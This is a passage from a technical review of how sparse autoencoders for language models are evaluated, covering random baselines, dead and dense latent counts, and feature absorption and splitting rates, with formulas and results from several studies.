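| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Sparse probing selects the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other texts, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents alters one fact and leaves others intact. For example, one edit replaces the values of some latents on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

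Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results by saying that their baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder and the probing score from the frozen decoder. No single baseline came that close on all three. The frozen decoder that scored 0.69 also contained some information about Gemma, because its directions came from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations. With uniformly random directions, it scored 0.669.

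Many of the results also don't support saying that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones. The researchers trained each SAE three times and made 30 comparisons between trained and frozen versions, using two designs on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With three runs each, a difference that is not significant may still be real.

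The editing comparison is informative mainly for layer 12 of Gemma. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527, and the trained SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma scored about 0.51. When trained SAEs score this close to 0.5, the comparison can show almost no advantage from training.

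### What the frozen versions can still learn

An obvious reply to the frozen-decoder results is that the encoder is still trained. Explanation tests depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so a random decoder direction need not make the firing harder to describe. The much lower scores with a frozen encoder support this reply. Explanation scores detect a dictionary whose latents respond to random directions, but they provide little evidence about whether the decoder directions are right.

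This gap is serious for someone who wants to use a latent to change the model's behaviour, because the decoder supplies the direction of the change. Causal editing fills part of the gap, since the frozen decoder scored only 0.554 on layer 12.

Even the frozen encoder had some high-scoring latents. A trained language model gives related texts similar activations, so a random direction with a high enough threshold can sometimes pick out a coherent group. Korznikov and colleagues found latents for words expressing kindness, references to future events and names of sports teams. These examples were chosen from the best latents in the frozen versions, but they are more abstract than the single words that dominate the random Pythia models.

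The soft-frozen decoder invites a different reply, which is that it can move a long way. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. A latent that starts perpendicular to one of the model's features can therefore turn towards it until their similarity reaches

$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$$

In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So a soft-frozen latent can end up much closer to a feature than a random latent would. It can get about as close as the weaker trained SAEs did on average in Chanin's artificial test, although that test used a different space.

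Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen latent can align exactly with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct if the feature could point in any direction, but a latent can be useful without exact alignment. Their tests with tighter limits give better evidence. The last row shows the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest turn | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
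|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Probing scores show no steady trend as the limit on how far the decoder directions can move tightens, so that freedom does not explain the soft-frozen SAE's probing score. Editing scores get worse, and most of the drop comes when the directions cannot move at all. For editing, small movements seem to matter a good deal, and calling the soft-frozen decoder random is misleading. The researchers did not repeat the explanation test under the tighter limits.

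In one ordinary SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still close to where they had started. This is another reason to take the soft-frozen baseline seriously, since it shows that an SAE can reconstruct well without moving its directions far from random ones.

The frozen encoder can be identified by its low explanation score, and the frozen decoder by its low explained variance and editing scores. The soft-frozen decoder is harder to detect. Its explained variance of 0.785 is below the 0.852 of its trained counterpart, but about the same as that of fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU design. Someone who saw only the 0.785 and an explanation score of 0.88 would have no reason to suspect a problem.

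For this reason, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each measure. One of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so a developer with dictionaries of that size would need only modest extra compute. Outsiders could make the same comparison only if they had the training data and settings.

### Scores designed to fail on random dictionaries

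Another approach is to build a baseline into the score. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) does this for a model's weights. A weight counts as interpretable only if its description scores well on new text and confidently above a "not-interpretable" baseline. Under this rule, ordinary dense models lost most of their apparent interpretability, while models trained to have few non-zero weights kept much of theirs. Nobody has shown that the rule works for SAE latents.

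For SAEs on vision models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, replace the language model's descriptions with human labels. They use photographs of birds labelled with attributes such as "spotted breast", and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each label, they look for up to three latents that together fire on the images with that label and on no others. They allow several latents because a dictionary may split one concept among them. If *yₐ* records which images have label *a*, and *ŷₐ* records the images on which at least one of the chosen latents fires, the score is

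$$\text{MATCHScore}=\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}F_1(y_a,\hat y_a)$$

where *A* is the number of labels. Larger dictionaries get better matches by luck, because they offer more latents to choose from. To compare dictionaries of different sizes, the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE.

A latent might match a label only because two things often appear together, such as a kind of bird and its usual background. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example turning a solid breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents changed too:

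$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here Δ is the average change in whether the latents matched to an attribute fire when the edit adds or removes that attribute. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 60% of the pairs and those for "solid" switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

Both scores dropped clearly when researchers replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or random activations, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing measures were less reliable. One barely changed, another worked on the scenes but not on the birds, and the third scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones.

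The two new scores can also disagree. With TopK SAEs trained on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. A good match can therefore be a coincidence of the data, and detecting this requires the edited images.

Klotz and colleagues did not test the scores on partly frozen SAEs or on vision models with random weights, so their results do not show whether the scores would pass these harder checks. Neither formula includes the decoder, so an SAE with a trained encoder and random decoder directions might do well on both. Using labelled concepts does not by itself rule this out, because sparse probing also uses them, and the SAE with a frozen decoder scored within 0.03 of the trained SAE on that test.

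The scores also need data that few developers have for language models. The bird collection has 312 labelled attributes, and the edited pairs cover 45 attribute concepts in 33 classes of bird. Someone had to check the edits by hand and discard the failures. A text version would need passages labelled for many concepts and pairs of passages that differ in only one concept. It would still cover only the concepts on the list. A list of 4,096 concepts, matching the number of latents in the largest dictionary that Klotz and colleagues tested, would leave most of a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of latents unexamined.

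## What dead and dense latents show

Counts of dead and dense latents cover the whole dictionary, unlike scores based on labelled concepts. Anyone with the SAE, the model and enough text can compute the counts by recording how often each latent fires. This makes them easy to check, but their relation to the dictionary's quality is less clear.

### How the counts depend on their thresholds

Suppose someone runs *N* tokens of text through a dictionary of *n* latents, and latent *i* fires on *cᵢ* of them. The two fractions are

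$$\text{dead}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i=0],\qquad \text{dense}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{c_i}{N}>\tau\right]$$

where τ is a firing frequency that the researcher chooses, often 10%.

The dead fraction depends heavily on *N*. Imagine a latent for the name of a small town, which fires on one token in ten million. If each firing is independent of the others, the chance that the latent stays silent for *N* tokens is about

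$$e^{-N/10^7}$$

The chance that the latent never fires is 90% over one million tokens and about 0.005% over 100 million, so it will probably count as dead on the shorter text and almost certainly count as live on the longer one. Names tend to cluster in real text, which makes long stretches without firing more likely than this calculation assumes, but many latents that count as dead on a short text will still count as live on a longer one.

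Researchers use very different values of *N*. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, use 100,000 held-out examples because they found that their dead fractions barely changed beyond that point. Most dead latents in that study seem never to fire at all, but in *SynthSAEBench* some latents that counted as dead over a million samples still fired occasionally.

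A fixed *N* is also a stricter test for latents in larger dictionaries. The average firing frequency is L0 divided by *n*, so with an L0 of 100, the average latent in a dictionary of 16,384 fires about 61,000 times in 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of 16 million, the average latent fires about 60 times, and many fire much less often than that.

Measuring the dense fraction takes far less text, since a million tokens are plenty to estimate a frequency of around 10%. The fraction depends mainly on the threshold τ. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues set τ at 10%. In the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, they found jumps in the share of latents that fire on more than 5% or 10% of tokens, but no jumps at 20% or 30%.

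L0 also limits how many latents can be dense. The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0, so fewer than L0/τ of them can exceed τ. With an L0 of 100 and a τ of 10%, fewer than 1,000 latents can be dense, which is 6% of a dictionary of 16,384 but 0.1% of a dictionary of a million. A larger dictionary can therefore have a smaller percentage of dense latents without having fewer of them.

Researchers define "firing" differently. Most count any activation above zero, but Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, count a latent as firing only when it reaches 60% of its maximum activation, which makes every latent appear to fire less often.

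### Why latents die and how researchers revive them

Training changes a weight only if a small change in it would affect the loss. When a latent is silent, a small change in its weights normally leaves it silent, so the loss stays the same. If *wᵢ* is the latent's encoder row and *dᵢ* its decoder column, the gradients for one token are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}\,\mathbf{1}[h_i>0]\;x,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i}=h_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat{x}}$$

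Both are zero when *hᵢ* is zero, so a latent that never activates on the training text will stay inactive unless something else in the SAE changes.

One remedy, resampling, periodically gives dead latents new weights, pointing them towards directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. Another is an auxiliary loss, which supplies the missing gradient. In the version by Gao and colleagues, the dead latents with the highest values before the cut-off try to reconstruct the error that the live latents leave behind:

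$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2,\qquad e=x-\hat{x}$$

Here *ê* is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error *e*. Training adds this term to the main loss with a small weight, so dead latents can learn something useful and begin to fire normally. An earlier method, ghost gradients, also sends a gradient through a reconstruction made from dead latents.

The auxiliary loss can eliminate nearly all dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Gemini. With 64 latents active at a time, the loss cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 (29%) to 38 (0.4%). Without the loss, the dead fraction also fell when more latents were active, to 14% with 128 and 4% with 256.

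MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, saw the same pattern in SAEs for the forecasting model GraphCast. They used an auxiliary loss throughout, but the sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived them all.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that the loss usually applies ReLU to the dead latents too, so a latent with a negative value on every token contributes nothing to *ê* and still gets no gradient. The paper instead uses a "leaky" function, which lets a gradient through when the value is negative.

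### The same recipe on different models

In a study published in May 2026, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same design, settings and auxiliary losses on several kinds of model. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. The dead fraction also varied within the protein model ESM3, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

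They trace the difference to activation outliers, meaning dimensions of the activation vector that have a large and nearly constant value. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with an encoder weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets +10 on every token, which swamps everything else, so it always fires. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 on every token and never fires. Before training, the value of any latent splits in the same way:

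$$z_i=w_i\cdot\mu+w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

where μ is the average activation vector. The first term is the same for every token, and only the second responds to the text. To compare the two, Simon and colleagues use the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. If the initial weights are random, the share of latents that never rise above zero is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

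where Φ is the normal distribution function and *C* is about 4.26 for 100,000 examples. This gives almost no dead latents when γ is 1, 20% when γ is 5 and 39% when γ is 15. It can never exceed 50%, because about half of the latents start with a positive offset.

TopK SAEs do worse, because a latent with a positive value is still silent if *K* others are always larger. The formula becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(t-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad t=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{K}{n}\right)$$

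AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15. With the study's default settings of 64 active latents out of 8,192, the formula gives 98% dead latents, and the researchers measured the same share before training. For a middle layer of ESM3, with a γ of about 8, the formula gives 97%, but they measured 83%. They report that real activations sometimes have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would cause some latents to fire that the formula counts as dead. Across 454 layers from language, vision, protein and genome models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of dead latents in untrained TopK SAEs.

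Training can undo the damage, because the SAE subtracts a bias vector from the activations and can learn to match that vector to their average. But the bias takes many steps to learn when the average is large. On artificial data with a γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps. The auxiliary loss helped little in these cases, because most of the dead latents had negative values and got no gradient from it.

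Starting the bias at the average solved most of the problem. Before any training, it cut the dead fraction from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to near zero on ESM3. It also improved the dictionaries. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents had a good match for 100 of 187 biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents had a good match for only 73.

In this case, a high dead fraction accompanied a worse dictionary. Another treatment, which rescales each activation vector, cut the dead fraction on the same ESM3 layer from about 75% to about 20%, but the resulting dictionary matched fewer concepts than the untreated one. A developer who chose between these two dictionaries by dead fraction would have picked the worse one.

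Much of the 72% dead fraction on AlphaFold3 therefore reflects the model's activations rather than careless training. A high dead fraction is more suspicious for a language model, because Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

### Published figures for large dictionaries

In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary at the time were alive, so about 65% were dead. Their own largest dictionary, for OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million latents, of which 7% were dead. They credit the lower fraction to the auxiliary loss and to initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests.

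Both companies used the 10-million-token rule, so the figures are roughly comparable. By this measure, the OpenAI dictionary had about 15 million live latents, more than the Anthropic one, although it had less than half as many latents in total. This doesn't show which dictionary was better, because they were trained on activations from different models.

The dead fraction gives the effective size of a dictionary, which is the number of latents in use. It also shows how much of the training was wasted. An SAE normally computes a value for every latent on every token, so when 65% are dead, about two thirds of the encoder's computation has no effect on the output. Gao and colleagues found that having many dead latents also made the reconstruction substantially worse.

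### Deleting the dead latents

A developer can bring the dead fraction to zero after training without improving the dictionary at all. The reconstruction is a sum over latents, and the dead ones contribute nothing to it:

$$\hat{x}=b_D+\sum_{i\,\text{live}}h_i d_i+\sum_{i\,\text{dead}}0\cdot d_i$$

Deleting the last sum leaves every reconstruction unchanged. This also holds for TopK SAEs, because a dead latent was never among the *K* largest. For an imaginary dictionary of 10,000 latents, the published figures would change like this:

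| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Dead fraction | 30% | 0% |
| L0 | 50 | 50 |
| Explained variance | 80% | 80% |
| Dense latents | 20 (0.20%) | 20 (0.29%) |

The average explanation score would not change either, because the tests sample only live latents. The percentage of latents that are dense would go up, even though the dense latents themselves would be unchanged.

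Deleting dead latents is certain to leave the reconstructions unchanged only on the tokens that the developer used to identify those latents. If the latent for the small town never activated on that text, deleting it would remove the town from the dictionary. Some deletions are harmless, but a developer who used too short a text could lose rare concepts and still report a dead fraction of zero.

Someone could also raise the dead fraction as high as they liked, without making the dictionary any worse, by adding latents that never fire. The number of live latents, 7,000 in the example, is the same in both cases, so it is the better figure to publish. It is still only an upper limit on the number of concepts, because several latents may represent the same concept.

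A dictionary can also have almost no dead latents and still be hard to interpret. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examines an SAE trained on a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The researchers found enough examples to describe and score 99.5% of its 16,384 latents, so very few can have been dead. Yet 46% had a detection F1 below 0.5, the level of random guessing in their test, and only 1.8% scored above 0.75. Some of the low scores may be due to the explainer being given only text, since some latents may respond to images. The researchers also accidentally trained the SAE with its nested levels in reverse order, which seems to have made it slightly less interpretable.

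### Are dense latents artefacts?

A latent that fires on a third of all tokens looks like a training failure in a dictionary meant to be sparse, and the texts that activate it often have no obvious theme. Some researchers have therefore added penalties to the training loss to remove such latents.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the SAE's training or from the model. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents and removed that subspace from the model's activations. They then trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned almost no dense latents. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

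This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but other experiments are needed to show that the model uses it. The outlier study is a reason for caution, because a large constant offset can also produce latents that fire on everything, and removing the offset's direction would make these disappear too.

The dense latents also have an unusual geometry, because many form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. For each latent, Sun and colleagues looked for the partner that gives the highest value of

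$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos\!\left(w_i,w_j\right)\cos\!\left(d_i,d_j\right)$$

Two latents with opposite encoder directions and opposite decoder directions score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, probably because a latent can't be negative. If a variable in the model can go above or below a middle value, an SAE needs one latent for each side, and each will fire often. A count of dense latents can therefore be up to twice the number of dense directions in the model.

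Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six kinds:

| Kind | What the latents track or do |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from one text to the next |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which affect how certain the model's prediction is |
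| Alphabet | Make next tokens with a particular first letter more or less likely |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" |
| PCA | The direction along which the activations vary most |

A model would need to track several of these all the time. For example, position in a sentence always matters for predicting a full stop, so a latent for position should be dense.

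The evidence that the model uses dense latents is stronger for some than for others. When the researchers removed the direction of one nullspace pair, the model's predictions became more certain, but removing some other nullspace latents had almost no effect. The PCA latents have a label, but their meaning is unclear.

For context-binding latents, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent of a pair and asked a language model which latent the resulting text resembled. One pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. The language model rated 4% of the results unclear when it was given examples from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts. Explainers are normally given examples from many texts, so such a latent will usually get a vague description and a poor explanation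 score, even though it may do something specific in each text.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, because Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and most of their analysis covers one model. They suspect that some of the unexplained latents are noisy mixtures of several rare features. Dense latents might also span the right subspace together without any single latent matching a variable in the model.

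### Whether frequent latents are harder to describe

Karvonen and colleagues track dense latents because these tend to be less interpretable, but other studies give conflicting evidence. In small language models, Cunningham and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.09 between a latent's average activation and its simulation score. Latents that fire often tend to have a higher average activation, though the two measures are not the same. The skew of a latent's activations had a correlation of 0.20 with its score, so latents with usually low and occasionally very high activations tended to score slightly better.

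Gao and colleagues even found dense latents easy to describe, but this was because their test counted only whether a latent fired. Simple token patterns therefore scored well on latents that fire almost everywhere. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, each token activated 512 of them, so the average latent fired on a quarter of tokens.

In the radiology model, Bouzid and colleagues saw no correlation between firing frequency and detection score. The most frequent latent, active on 99.3% of samples, had an F1 of 0.40, and another, active on 86.8%, scored 0.67. Some of the highest-scoring latents fired very rarely, such as one for a raised diaphragm that scored 0.97 and fired on 159 of 500,000 samples.

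Jedryszek and Crook found a much clearer result in Boltz-1, a protein model. They used the intruder test, which needs no description, and almost none of the frequent latents had a recognisable pattern. Even among the rarer latents they tried next, only 17 of 141 passed.

Their judge mostly looked for a shared amino acid, which may explain part of the difference. Proteins contain 20 standard amino acids, so a latent that responds to only one cannot fire on a large share of positions. A dense latent would have to represent something else, which this judge would probably miss.

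These studies used different definitions of frequency and different tests, so they cannot settle the question. They do show that dense latents are not always bad or hard to describe.

### What a reader can infer from each count

A high dead fraction shows that a dictionary is smaller than advertised, provided that the developer measured it on enough text. For a language model, it also suggests that better training could have prevented the dead latents. It is not evidence against the live latents, which may be excellent.

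A low dead fraction shows that an SAE's effective size is close to its stated size. It is almost no evidence of quality, because an untrained dictionary can have one too. The centred SAE on ESM3 had almost no dead latents before its first training step, when all its latents still pointed in random directions. Although the dead fraction is one of the easiest statistics to recompute, a low value does not distinguish a trained SAE from this null baseline.

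A high count of dense latents is a reason to look at them individually, because the count alone cannot show whether they represent the model accurately. They may do so if many of them form opposite pairs or follow position in the text. But if they fire on every input and removing them changes nothing, they may only reflect an offset in the activations.

A low count of dense latents is no more reassuring. In the retraining experiment, the SAE with the fewest dense latents was trained without part of the model's activations. Penalising dense latents may likewise lower the count by removing a real signal in the model from the SAE's latents, or by spreading that signal over many rarer latents.

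## What absorption and splitting rates show

Absorption rates give some evidence about whether a latent fires in the right places, which firing frequencies do not. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues introduced them in *A is for Absorption* (2024) after studying the S latent from the earlier example, which comes from one of Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The latent detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The model itself can name the first letter of "short".

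The researchers checked whether the "short" latent supplies the missing letter. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the activations that best indicates an initial S. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction as the S latent does. When the researchers zeroed latents one at a time, zeroing the "short" latent hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than zeroing any other. After they removed the S direction from that latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

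### Why training leaves gaps

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the gap in a toy model with four features, which had perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned one latent per feature. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, just as "short" always begins with S. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned to add both directions. The other two latents did not change.

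The table shows the two solutions for the S example.

| Input | S latent, no absorption | "short" latent, no absorption | S latent, absorption | "short" latent, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snow" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "short" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both reconstruct the input perfectly, but absorption needs only one active latent for "short". To prove that training favours it, Chanin and colleagues let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Let *f*₁ be the direction of the general feature and *f*₂ that of the specific one. The general latent detects *f*₁ − δ*f*₂ and adds *f*₁, while the specific latent detects *f*₂ and adds *f*₂ + δ*f*₁. On an input with both features, the latents take the values 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

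$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the average total activity is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta)+p_{\text{general only}}$$

With the toy model's frequencies, it falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, so a penalty on activity pushes δ towards 1.

This proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer, but many SAEs fix its length at 1. With the length fixed, the specific latent must fire at √2 (about 1.41), which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for directions of fixed length. It adds that TopK SAEs have the same incentive, because full absorption frees one of the *K* places for another latent.

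A gap in a latent's firing can be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of feature 0, its latent often fired weakly rather than not at all. With both features at full strength, the latent reached 0.22 instead of 1, and it stopped firing when feature 0 dropped to 0.75. When 5% of feature 1's occurrences lacked feature 0, the latent for feature 0 fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features.

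### How the original rates work

To measure splitting and absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues gave the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They recorded the activations at that word and used them to train one probe per letter.

For splitting, they looked for the group of *k* latents that best detects a letter and increased *k* one step at a time. They counted a split when one more latent raised the F1 by more than 0.03:

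$$F_1(k+1)-F_1(k)>0.03$$

In one dictionary, the letter L has separate latents for uppercase and lowercase. Together, they detect the letter clearly better than either does alone.

For absorption, they took the words that the probe correctly assigned to a letter but on which all of that letter's latents were silent. For each word, they estimated how much setting each latent to zero would lower the model's preference for the right letter, measured as

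$$m=g_y-\frac{1}{25}\sum_{l\neq y} g_l$$

where *g* is the model's raw score for a letter and *y* is the correct one. A word counts as absorbed if the latent whose removal does the most harm passes two tests. Its direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's, and its effect must be at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe correctly assigns to the letter}}$$

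Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S, the S latents miss 90 of them, and 60 of those 90 pass both tests. The absorption rate is 6%, although the latents miss 9% of the words. Someone who wants to use the latents as a detector also needs the miss rate.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In the Gemma dictionaries, absorption was more common with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and both absorption and splitting were more common at lower L0. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and at high L0 they did the opposite. On average, the latents detected letters best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, but no dictionary matched the probe.

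### What the original rate leaves out

The researchers chose the cut-offs by inspecting examples, and different cut-offs would give a different rate. They also think the measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where none of the letter's latents fire and one replacement latent clearly dominates. It misses cases where the letter's latents fire weakly, as in the toy model, and cases where several latents share the letter's direction.

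The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it gives its answer, so removing a latent at the word has little effect.

The absorption rate can also be misleadingly low, because a word counts as absorbed only if some latent clearly represents its letter. In a dictionary of random directions, the letter would be spread thinly over many latents, so the rate should be close to zero even though no latent detects the letter. The early ReLU SAEs in SAEBench are a milder case, since their low absorption probably came from dead latents. A low rate is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the dictionary has good latents for the concept.

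### SAEBench's revised version

Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure after manual inspection turned up cases that the original had missed. Their version covers partial absorption and absorption by several latents, and works at every layer. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the scoring rules in detail. If *p* is the probe's direction, with length 1, each latent contributes

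$$h_i\,(d_i\cdot p)$$

to the letter, and the activation *x* contains *x* · *p* of it in total. The rules give two rates:

| Rate | What the letter's own latents do | What other latents must do |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption | All stay silent | One latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025, supplies at least 40% of the total |
| Mean absorption | Supply less than the total | Up to three latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, together supply at least 40% |

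Full absorption counts each word as either absorbed or not, while mean absorption gives each word a fraction based on how much the other latents contribute. If the S latent fires at a third of its usual strength and two other latents supply half of the S direction, the word adds to the mean rate but not to the full rate.

Because these rules do not involve removing latents and observing how the model's answer changes, they work in late layers, but they no longer test whether the model uses the absorbed direction.

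Mean and full absorption rates can move in opposite directions. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2. As L0 rose from 60 to 240, mean absorption rose from 11.6% to 23.1%, while full absorption fell from 22.0% to 17.8%. Full absorption can be higher because it counts replacements with a much lower cosine similarity. Two developers could therefore report 12% and 22% absorption for the same SAE with an L0 of 60, depending on which rate they used.

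The rise in the mean rate also conflicts with the earlier finding that sparser dictionaries absorb more. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs showed the same rise on GPT-2. Both the model and the measure differ from those in the original experiments, so either could explain the conflict.

### Whether letters can stand in for other concepts

First letters are convenient to test because every word has an unambiguous one, but the test covers only spelling. Dalili and Mahdavi extended it to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They used occurrences of each family's members in ordinary text instead of spelling prompts.

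SASA's developers compared it with three standard designs. SASA replaces single latents with groups of six that switch on and off together. The table gives mean absorption in percent for dictionaries of equal size on GPT-2.

| SAE | Letters, L0 of 60 | Families, L0 of 60 | Letters, L0 of 120 | Families, L0 of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 49.2 | 21.7 | 52.7 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 48.8 | 25.3 | 55.2 |
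| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 32.0 | 37.5 | 46.4 |
| SASA | 10.7 | 5.5 | 11.3 | 23.9 |

The three standard designs have higher rates on families than on letters, and they rank differently. At both levels of sparsity, the Matryoshka SAE did worst of the three on letters and best on families. The family rates are noisy, with a standard deviation of 18 points across three training runs for TopK at an L0 of 120, so small gaps between designs on families are weak evidence of a real difference. At an L0 of 60, though, someone who picked BatchTopK for its low letter rate would have got one of the two worst dictionaries on families.

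SASA's advantage on families depends partly on whether latents or groups are scored. For letters, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each latent in a group separately, but for families they scored each group as a whole so that the result would not depend on how its six directions are arranged. A group of six can cover more of a family than a single latent can, so this comparison favors SASA.

The family rate may also count splitting as absorption. For example, a dictionary might have an accurate latent for each of 16 equally common animals but no latent for animals in general. For letters, the search for a concept's own latents stops at ten. If it has the same limit here, it will find ten of the animal latents, because even the tenth raises the F1 by about 0.05. The other six could then count as absorbing latents, giving a full absorption rate of up to 38%, even though the dictionary has no general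 latent that could have a gap. A published rate for families is easier to interpret if the developer also reports how many latents the search selected for each family and what they detect.

### Three meanings of absorption

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, distinguish three meanings of the word, which correspond to different questions and different results.

| Meaning | Question | Results that concern it |
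|---|---|---|
| Subset skipping | Does a latent for a concept stay silent on some cases of it? | The rates of Chanin and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues, and Dalili and Mahdavi |
| Firing on one sample | Does a specific latent fire on a particular input? | Zhang and colleagues' first test on a real model |
| Structure of the dictionary | Does a shared direction take the place of specific ones? | Zhang and colleagues' threshold and their later test |

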